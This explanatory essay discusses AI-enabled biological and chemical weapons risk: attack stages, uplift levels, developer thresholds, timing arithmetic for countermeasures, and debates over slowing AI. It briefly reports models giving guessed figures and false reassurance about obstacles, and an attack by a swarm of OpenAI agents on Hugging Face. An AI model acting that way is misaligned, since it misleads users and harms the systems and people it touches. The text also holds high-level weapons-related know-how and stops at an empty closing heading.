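# Acting on AI-Enabled Biological and Chemical Weapons Risk Before the Capability Matures

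## What the dispute is about

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to cause illness, and chemical weapons use toxic substances to injure or kill. Both are hard to make and hard to use well. Since about 2023, AI developers, governments and security researchers have argued over whether AI systems will make this easier, so that more people could make such weapons or skilled people could make worse ones. In the worst case, the harm could be very large. In a podcast from RAND (2026), a US research institute, the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra described planning for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused 7 million confirmed deaths. She pointed out that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, so nature has already produced a pandemic of that size.

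The dispute is about how large the danger is and whether to start building countermeasures before there is clear evidence of it. A countermeasure is anything that makes an attack harder to carry out or less harmful, from a chatbot filter to a vaccine. The lead time, from the decision to build a countermeasure until it works in practice, ranges from months to decades, while AI developers release new models several times a year. People who wait for clear evidence before starting on a vaccine may therefore start too late. But starting on every countermeasure now could be expensive and restrict useful research, even if the threat never comes.

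### From intent to attack

Attackers have to complete four stages. First they plan, which means choosing a weapon and a target and working out what the task requires. Then they acquire materials and equipment, produce the weapon in a quantity and condition that will do harm, and deliver it to its victims.

Experts disagree about how hard the later stages are. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two camps. The less worried camp holds that constructing, storing and spreading a biological weapon involves many more points of failure than most people realise, and cites the lack of major attacks in recent decades despite constant warnings. The more worried camp cites experiments in which researchers built powerful viruses from commercially available inputs. Both camps can cite the anthrax letters of 2001, because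 the sender had deadly spores but, according to CNAS, more effective dispersal would have made the attack considerably worse.

AI systems can help more with some of these stages than others. Planning mostly requires information, and AI systems already do it well. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on exercises in which specialists in biological and chemical defence worked with a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards. The specialists found it very strong at high-level tasks such as choosing scenarios and working out logistics, and very reliable for reviewing scientific literature. At the acquisition stage, an AI system cannot supply samples or equipment, but it may help a buyer get past the controls on them. Guerra counts this risk separately from help with the weapon itself.

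Opinions differ most about production. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. CNAS was particularly concerned about AI systems that help users work out why an experiment failed, because this shortens the trial and error needed to produce a working biological agent. It also drew attention to cloud labs, companies that run experiments for remote customers, because they could replace some of the hands-on expertise an attacker lacks. Most, but not all, cloud labs screen their orders. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* takes a middle position, that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier but not an absolute one.

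AI help with planning alone would raise a group's chance of success, but much less than help that extended to the laboratory and later stages, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If a group has an even chance of getting through each of the four stages, independently of the others, its chance of completing them all is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. An AI system that raises the chance at the planning stage alone to 90 per cent lifts the total to about 11 per cent. One that does the same at every stage lifts it to about 66 per cent.

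### Two kinds of AI and two kinds of user

General language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and answer in text. They can explain, plan and troubleshoot, and anyone who can write a question can use them. With access to software tools, they become agents that can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and propose new sequences. It takes training to use them well, and more training to build and test what they propose. In an experiment mentioned on the RAND podcast, scientists showed that AI models can design entirely new viruses, in this case ones that infect bacteria and not people.

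In one common view of the risk, language models could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while design tools could increase the harm the worst attacks could do. That division has become less clear because a general chatbot now does some of the work that used to require a separate tool. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that sets out the developer's tests of a new model, Anthropic described a test with 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model had to estimate whether each variant would assemble correctly. Using only its general knowledge of biology, it did better than a basic application of ESM-2, an AI model trained specifically on proteins. A more advanced use of ESM-2 was not part of the comparison, and predicting whether a shell will assemble is far from designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic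 calls the test a necessary but insufficient indicator.

The potential users range from novices to trained scientists and state-backed teams. A novice in this debate usually has a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no specialised experience. The scientists and state-backed teams already have laboratories, materials and tacit knowledge. CNAS observed that different obstacles have limited non-state attackers and states. Terrorist groups and lone attackers have repeatedly tried to use biological weapons and mostly failed because the work is difficult. States could overcome the difficulty, as the Soviet Union did on a very large scale, but have had little reason to use such unwieldy and imprecise weapons. AI might reduce the difficulty for novices. It would matter more to states if it made the weapons more precise, a possibility CNAS described as speculative.

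The same advice is also more useful to an expert than to a novice. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of about a factor of ten, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. A model may therefore become useful to experts before novices, although public discussion often treats novices as the more immediate danger.

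Some evidence about the expert end already exists, but it is ambiguous. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had banned working scientists in five cases where their use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* adds that in each case the company suspected a link to a government or military in a country where it does not offer its services, or had found deliberate concealment. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same biology experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and an AI developer who sees only the conversation often cannot tell which.

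### What a "mature" capability would be

People who say the capability is near or far off do not always mean the same capability. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they had before, usually the internet. "Mature" could refer to uplift at any of four levels.

1. Better access to known information. The system finds and summarises what textbooks and papers already contain, faster than a search engine would.
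2. Practical help for novices with known agents. The system guides someone with a basic technical background through the making of a weapon that others have made before.
3. Help for experts. The system saves trained people time and fills gaps in fields next to their own.
4. Design of novel agents. The system supplies the rare expertise that a team would need to create a weapon that does not yet exist.

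A model that makes mistakes can reach the third of these levels before it is dependable at the second, so models may not reach the levels in order.

The developers' own categories roughly fit this scale. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article on the 2025 version of the company's safety rules, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That puts High at the second level. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, help from successive models adds up, even if each new model may look like a small step beyond the one before. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.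 At a further level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of o3, then a leading OpenAI model, to reach High (Fortune, 2025). By October, several leading developers had released their most advanced models with extra safeguards as a precaution, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. The definition of High may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

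Anthropic uses two categories, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and also deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 belongs to the second level, as OpenAI's High does, but its bar differs because it includes deployment and requires a catastrophic potential that the definition of High does not mention. CB-2 belongs to the fourth level. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic's test case is a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

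Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Three weeks earlier, writing about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it classed its models as CB-1 conservatively. The CB-2 finding rests on weaknesses that Anthropic saw in Mythos 5.1, several of which Opus 5.5 had not overcome. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Anthropic made both findings itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, notes how far the CB-2 finding depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants.

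The third level, help for experts, falls between Anthropic's two categories. A March 2025 version of the company's safety policy included a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company has since rewritten the policy, and it revised the threshold for novel weapons again in May 2026. Yet current models may already matter most at this level. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When biology experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer), their median score was 2, which represents saving an expert meaningful time. The chemistry experts split: two judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable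 expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the scores indicate little more than a range.

### Countermeasures and timing

Countermeasures either restrict access or protect the public once someone has released an agent. To restrict access, AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over questions and answers, and reserve sensitive capabilities for customers whose identity they have checked. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) mentions one such scheme, under which organisations can apply to Anthropic if its safeguards hinder their biological research. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders and customers. Protections after a release include systems that detect an outbreak early, masks, clean indoor air, drugs, antidotes and vaccines.

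Restrictions on access can be quick to introduce, but they work only on people who have to go through the point being controlled. Protection takes longer to build but works no matter how the attacker got the weapon. Much of it would also help against natural outbreaks, and CNAS found little disagreement that US defences against large biological threats of any origin are inadequate. Guerra's strategy at RAND combines nine measures, on the reasoning that an attacker can get round any single measure.

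Suppose a government decides today to build a defence with a lead time of *L* years, and a dangerous capability becomes widely usable in *T* years. If *L* is longer than *T*, the capability will be usable for *L* − *T* years before the defence is ready. This is the unprotected period. With a lead time of five years and a capability two years away, it lasts three years. Nobody knows *T*, and *L* depends partly on money and political will.

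There are four positions on how to respond to this problem. Some hold that the main countermeasures must be working before AI capability advances further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a similar view and wants development to proceed at a rate that keeps safety practices ahead of capabilities. Others would let AI development continue and use the time to build defences as fast as possible, partly with the help of AI itself. A third group would set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability fixed in advance, and apply stated safeguards once a test shows that a model has reached a threshold or can no longer rule it out. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments. Sceptics would hold back costly measures aimed specifically at AI until someone has shown that AI systems make real attacks easier, and not only that they score well on tests.

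## The case for putting countermeasures in place first

The case for early countermeasures holds even if today's AI systems are not good enough for an attacker. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, an economics newsletter article, suggests, as a rule of thumb, judging AI by what it will be able to do when a full set of biological defences is ready, rather than by what it can do today.

### Four premises

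The argument has four premises, and different supporters stress different ones.

1. Countermeasures take longer to build than AI models take to improve.
2. Nobody can recall a dangerous capability after its release.
3. A pandemic agent spreads by itself, so one failure of prevention may be enough.
4. The first clear proof of the danger may be an attack.

Congress can take several years to act. In that time, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), AI could go from an amusing toy to a system more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields. Physical defences are also slow, because someone has to manufacture and distribute them. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei said defending against a pandemic virus would take several years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines.

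The RNA biologist Jeff Coller, in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, uses Operation Warp Speed to show how fast the work can go. Scientists designed a candidate vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and the United States had doses by the end of 2020. His timeline probably differs from Amodei's because Coller counts to the first doses, while Amodei seems to count the whole job of protecting a population. Both still favour preparing in advance. Coller wants a permanent version of Warp Speed, protected by statute so that it survives changes of administration, even if it goes unused for decades.

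The claim that nobody can recall a capability is strictly true of open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run without the developer, but not of models that run only on their developer's servers. In 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its Fable model, and the company withdrew the model worldwide, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. The suspension lasted several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. The claim therefore depends on thieves stealing a closed model, or on open-weight models catching up with the best closed ones. In Lawfare, a researcher who had led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI asked what would happen after the arrival of a "DeepSeek for bioweapons", a reference to the Chinese developer of open-weight models. The researcher meant a widely available model with dangerous biological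 abilities and perhaps no safeguards.

Pandemic agents differ from most other weapons because they are contagious. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, points out that neither the 2001 anthrax letters nor the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people, involved anything contagious. A contagious agent would keep spreading while defenders tried to detect it and organise vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. The motive for such an attack may be extremely rare, Amodei writes, but it "only has to materialize once". Coller supports a Senate bill that would make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but he applies the same reasoning to it, since screening would have to fail only once. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by a RAND team, defenders' only advantage is better access to money, equipment and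 open science, and that advantage may shrink.

Not every release would be a catastrophe. Amodei writes that killing millions would take a very high level of skill and a determined effort to spread the agent. The premise also does not cover anthrax or chemical agents, which do not spread from person to person the way influenza does.

An attack could be the first clear proof of the danger because testing is difficult. Evaluators can check whether a model can break into computers by letting it try on a copy of a real network, but they cannot let a novice finish making a pandemic virus. In June 2025, OpenAI was instead investing in laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, and it conceded that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, expects the help models give in biology to rise gradually, without crossing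 a single clear line. Coller adds that an engineered outbreak, unlike a natural one, need not begin among animals in one particular place, so the first evidence may be sick patients. The premise that an attack could come before clear proof is the easiest of the four to dispute, because partial evidence can build up long before any attack.

### The arithmetic of delay

For work that starts today, the unprotected period is *L* − *T* years, the lead time less the time until the capability is widely usable. If work starts *s* years from now instead, the countermeasure will work from year *s* + *L*, so:

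unprotected period = max(0, *s* + *L* − *T*)

The "max" takes the larger of the two values, so a defence that is ready early leaves an unprotected period of zero rather than a negative one. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | *s* | *L* | *T* | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 year |
| Wait two years for proof | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 years |
| Start now, and hold the capability back for a year | 0 | 4 | 4 | None |
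| Wait two years for proof, with a quick countermeasure | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |

A countermeasure will be ready in time only if work on it starts by year *T* − *L*, where *T* is the year the capability arrives and *L* is the countermeasure's lead time. If the capability is three years away and the countermeasure takes four years, that date passed a year ago, and each year of waiting adds another year without protection. Work on a countermeasure that takes one year could start two years from now and still finish in time. The timing argument is therefore much stronger for a slow countermeasure, such as a new vaccine, than for a filter on a chatbot.

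Uncertainty about *T* strengthens the case further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lead time is four years and the capability is equally likely to arrive in two years or in six. Starting today would leave a gap of two years in the first case and none in the second, for an average gap of one year. A calculation based only on the average arrival time of four years would show no gap, because it wrongly treats being ready two years early in one case as making up for being two years late in the other.

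The risk of a major attack accumulates the longer people go unprotected. If the chance were 5 per cent in each unprotected year, the chance of at least one major attack over three years would be about 14 per cent. Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and a few years.

The formula leaves out a lot, including that both dates stand for gradual changes. Half a stockpile of masks is already useful, and models may help experts long before they help novices.

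### The weak claim: start building now

People who accept the four premises can draw a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that governments and companies should start building countermeasures now, whatever happens to AI development. Starting now makes *s* in the formula as small as possible. The strong one is that developers must also hold back further capability until the countermeasures exist, which makes *T* larger.

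In June 2025, OpenAI made the weak claim about its own safeguards, writing that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong they should be. It had already put early versions on models such as o3, which it rated below its High threshold. It also called for defences outside AI models, including stronger DNA synthesis screening and earlier detection of new pathogens. It did not present these measures as a reason to slow its work on AI, and it planned to give vetted institutions access to its most helpful models for biology. Few people would defend waiting for an attack before choosing safeguards, though, and OpenAI left open the harder question of how much evidence short of an attack would justify expensive measures.

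RAND's nine-measure strategy, published in August 2026, is much broader. It would limit access to materials and dangerous information, detect misuse early and deter attackers. RAND counts public health preparedness among the deterrents, presumably because attackers have less to gain from starting an outbreak if they expect doctors to contain it quickly. Guerra, the lead author, wants the measures in place before they are strictly necessary. She told the Axios reporter Caitlin Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI had luckily not yet crossed "most dangerous thresholds". Some of the measures would hinder research. Much of the biological data that companies hold is already private, so new restrictions would fall mostly on open data from universities and research institutes. Guerra proposes tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists keep using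 the datasets that are easiest to misuse.

SecureBio's essay, from early July 2026, focuses on the institutions that would have to react when a model crosses into dangerous biological capability. SecureBio calls that point a "Bio Mythos" moment, after Claude Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software weaknesses pushed cyber risk to the top of the US policy agenda on AI. Anthropic had given selected companies and government agencies early access so they could find and repair their own weaknesses. SecureBio regards this as a success, but notes that it depended on a single company's decision. When Fable was released to the public two months later, officials had no settled process for judging its safeguards and improvised. Two months' warning may be enough to repair a lot of software, but developing and distributing a vaccine would take longer.

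SecureBio therefore wants three things ready in advance:

- The government should require independent biological tests of any model that it buys or deploys, and protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and fix what it finds.
- Evaluators should agree on standard tests, so that a score means the same thing for one model as for another.
- Developers should keep advanced biological capabilities from users whose identity they have not checked, under one national standard.

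SecureBio's evidence that the moment is approaching is the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests of biological skill into one score. Scores have risen over successive generations of models, although some newer models score lower than older ones because they refuse risky questions. A higher score does not prove that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. The three proposals would give governments warning and some control over access, but would not supply masks or vaccines. SecureBio also leaves open who would declare that a model had crossed the line and what would happen next.

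The weak claim appeals even to people who think the AI threat is distant or modest. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that designing novel organisms is considerably beyond today's most advanced AI systems. It still calls for action now, because DNA companies that screen orders against a fixed list of known dangers would miss new ones, and efforts to extend the lists could quickly fall behind. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a bioengineer for War on the Rocks, expresses doubt that AI can invent a virus from nothing and rejects extreme remedies such as bombing data centres. But it also calls for stronger defences, built around the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says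 that innovation and security must advance together. NTI had run an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which a fictional extremist group used AI tools to start a pandemic, with a scripted death toll of 60 million.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help produce biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how to test for it. He concedes that laws from that period could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. This is a good reason to be cautious about detailed rules for AI models, but a much weaker reason not to provide clean indoor air or spare vaccine capacity, which would help in any pandemic.

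### The strong claim: hold capability back

The strong claim is attractive because starting work on countermeasures now may no longer be enough. In the table's first case, work that begins today finishes a year after the capability arrives, so delaying the capability by a year would close the gap. But the strong claim also assumes that holding back is feasible, that rivals will do the same, and that somebody will use the extra time to finish the countermeasures.

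The need to use the extra time is easy to overlook. If developers hold a capability back for a year and governments respond by starting work a year later, *s* and *T* both rise by one and the unprotected period stays the same length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this is why he saw little sense in earlier proposals for a pause. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, so it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. For biological risk, however, a government could already have spent 2023 improving ventilation or stockpiling masks.

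By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. He said two developments had convinced him, AI's growing role in building its own successors and an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He named bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but it was not what changed his mind. He also proposed using the extra time mostly for work on AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better operations, alignment, research into what happens inside models, and more time for testing. Such work could make it harder to get biological help from a model, but it would not produce a vaccine. A slowdown on these terms would therefore shorten the unprotected period only if governments separately paid for physical defences.

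Amodei's other essays from 2026 deal with biology more directly, and they call for stronger measures as the evidence grows. In January he called biology the area that worried him most and expected prevention to remain the main defence, because an effective response to an outbreak is rarely fast enough. He wanted governments to begin with transparency rules and to take much stronger action only if there was stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June he thought that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of Mythos. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and a government power to block a model's release. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He asked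 for a slower pace but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This falls short of the strong claim that capability should wait for defences however long they take.

When the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. The commentator Zvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories are concerned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, which the world lacks, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. The letter does not mention biology, but in effect the signatories apply the weak claim to slowing AI development. The tools for a slowdown also take time to develop, and governments that start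 work on them only in an emergency will probably get them too late. The letter is also evidence, from people inside the companies, that holding back the whole frontier is not yet feasible.

A narrower version of the strong claim is more practical. Developers could hold back only the most dangerous biological capabilities and let everything else advance. SecureBio's rule on unverified users would do this, and Anthropic already does some of it. Owens reports that the company withholds protein design and some other research biology from general use in its most capable model. One developer can take this step alone and gain time without AI progress in general having to stop. However, it works only while the safeguards hold and nobody else releases an equally capable model without them. It also burdens legitimate biologists, who have to prove who they are before they can use the best tools.

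### The warning about mirror bacteria

The clearest case of people proposing action years before a capability exists is a 2024 warning by a group of prominent scientists against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of life could in principle exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things on Earth use only one form of most of them. Mirror bacteria would be complete organisms made of the reversed molecules. Amodei describes the warning in his January essay and explains that the enzymes that break down biological material might be unable to digest such organisms. Mirror bacteria could then multiply without control and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. Substantial scientific uncertainty remains about both how to make them and what they would do.

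According to a report that accompanied the warning, scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. The scientists who issued the warning still acted at once, because nobody could recall a self-replicating organism once it escaped, and the only conclusive test of the danger would be to make one.

Amodei has since extended the warning to AI. He fears that a model far more capable than today's could discover how to create mirror life much sooner, and then help someone do it. In the formula, AI would shorten *T* from decades but leave the lead time of any defence unchanged. He wants developers to treat this as a first-class risk, although he admits it is obscure and may seem unlikely.

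The comparison supports the weak claim well. It gives less support to a general halt in AI development, because mirror bacteria are much easier to give up. Nobody has made them, and creating them would be so difficult that few laboratories could try. Their benefits are also fairly easy to separate from the danger. For example, the medicines Amodei mentions that last longer in the body need mirror molecules but not a living mirror organism. General AI models, by contrast, are already in wide use, several companies compete to improve them, and their benefits are much harder to separate from the danger. A limit on one specialised biological design tool, or on the data needed to train it, would be a closer parallel.

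### If rivals do not wait

The usual objection to putting countermeasures in place first is that somebody else will go ahead without them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can risk slowing down alone. Competition puts pressure on even ordinary safeguards. Amodei says Anthropic's biological filters cost close to 5 per cent of what it spends on running some of its models, and a competitor could save that money by not using them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that not every organisation would take the same precautions.

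The objection fails against the weak claim, because a government can build physical defences whatever rival developers do. If rivals refuse to wait, the capability will arrive sooner, so the government has reason to start building defences earlier.

The objection is serious against the strong claim. A capability becomes widely usable as soon as any one developer releases it, so a company that holds back delays this only until its nearest rival catches up. If the leader waits two years and a rival is six months behind, the world gains six months. Amodei thinks Chinese developers can get within a few months of the American frontier through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He proposes widening the lead by denying China advanced chips and stopping large-scale distillation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi reports a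 further reply from November, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. If both are right, restraint by American companies could gain useful time, but probably not the several years that the slowest defences need.

Gaining more time than that would require an agreement with China, and the signs are mixed. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Amodei thinks a general speed limit on AI would be very difficult because of AI's military value, but he is more hopeful about biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism. Competing companies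 have also found biology easier to agree on. In June 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed a joint letter asking Congress for more safeguards against biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026).

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement with China. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post about Amodei's hopes, argues that other countries can detect a nuclear test, whereas a government can develop AI on isolated computers where no outsider can watch. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for years after it joined the 1972 treaty against such weapons, which supports the worry. But an agreement about which models developers release to the public would be much easier to enforce, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Each government could check the other's releases without inspecting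 laboratories. Such an agreement would not cover secret state programmes, but it would still restrict most terrorists and lone attackers, because they depend on models that anyone can get.

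## The case for building defences while AI development continues

Some people who want defences built quickly think that slowing AI in the meantime would be a mistake. AI models can help scientists design vaccines, detect outbreaks and screen DNA orders, so slowing AI could also slow defences. They would rather build defences faster than delay the dangerous capability, and they doubt that anyone can delay it for long. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling which AI systems exist and who has them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. The paper argues that governments should also work on adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. A stockpile of masks is one example, because it makes an attack less harmful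 regardless of who has the model.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders influence which technologies arrive first. Their example is climate change, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm that other technologies do. They would prioritise defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. In biology, a vaccine is defensive, a lock that stops a DNA-making machine from producing dangerous sequences is a safety technology, and a harmless virus studied in place of a dangerous one is a substitute.

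The approach requires someone to predict what a technology will do and have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. In the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022), they add that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That would include the present, since AI models with some biological skill are already widely used.

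However, only half of the proposal supports letting AI development continue. Sandbrink and colleagues also write that delaying or halting technologies that increase risk may be beneficial, and they kept this point in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they trace the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and note that people typically use it to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it. General AI models are hard to place in either group, because the same model can help with a vaccine and with a weapon. A funder can choose air filters over risky virus research, but delaying a general model delays both its good and bad uses.

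Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, opposes slowing down more firmly in *d/acc*, his abbreviation for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that technology and economic growth have done people so much good that any delay is very harmful, and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but does not expect such strategies to work forever.

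Buterin illustrates the goal with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day of its sequencing. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months, although the same virus might have been five times worse than COVID-19 if it had appeared twenty years earlier.

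Several partial defences can together make an outbreak shrink because their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others. Clean air that halves transmission reduces this to 1.5. Masks and isolation that prevent 40 per cent of the remaining infections reduce it to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks because the number is below 1. Neither measure would have been enough alone. Clean air also works without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen will be used.

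Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that AI may become extremely capable within a few years, long before these defences are finished. He calls this the most compelling objection he received. His first answer is to make people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. To make this possible, large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week.

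So even Buterin would keep an emergency brake, which he designed for AI systems that start to act dangerously themselves. It depends on noticing warning signs, and a terrorist who used AI to plan a biological attack might not give any.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner applies similar reasoning more directly to weapons. She agrees that terrorists will attempt attacks, that society is not ready, and that one attack could be catastrophic, but she disagrees that the only answer is to keep dangerous models out of people's hands indefinitely.

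Her reason is that any fixed level of AI ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. A task that first needs one of the world's best computing clusters may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can track the few developers at the frontier, because frontier models always need enormous resources. But the ability to help a novice make a known virus is a fixed capability, and governments could restrict it permanently only by watching more and more people with ordinary computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a related comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

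Toner therefore wants governments to use the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's appearance in a few controlled models and its wide availability, for example through an open-weight model. She says preparation can begin even earlier, once people can clearly forecast the capability. She would extend the preparation time at both ends, with better forecasts and limited delays to open releases. Her examples of what to do in the meantime include DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and broad-spectrum antivirals, though she says she is not a biosecurity expert.

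The buffer period for novices and known pathogens had already begun when Toner wrote. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Then, in July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available measure of how long a buffer lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The lag varies with the skill and the models compared. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months for understanding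 photographs of furniture assembly.

Individual comparisons can give longer lags. GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, scored 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released more than eight months later, scored 151.6, while open-weight models from earlier in 2026, such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, scored below GPT-5. The margins of error on these scores overlap heavily. The public tests behind such scores may also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones, although its data are imperfect.

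None of these estimates is specific to biology. An open-weight model could match a closed one in general ability and still lack some biological knowledge, or it could have that knowledge while lagging in general ability. The buffer could also end early if someone stole a closed model or found a technique that made models already in circulation much more capable. Toner raises the second possibility in discussing hacking.

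### Months of warning and years of work

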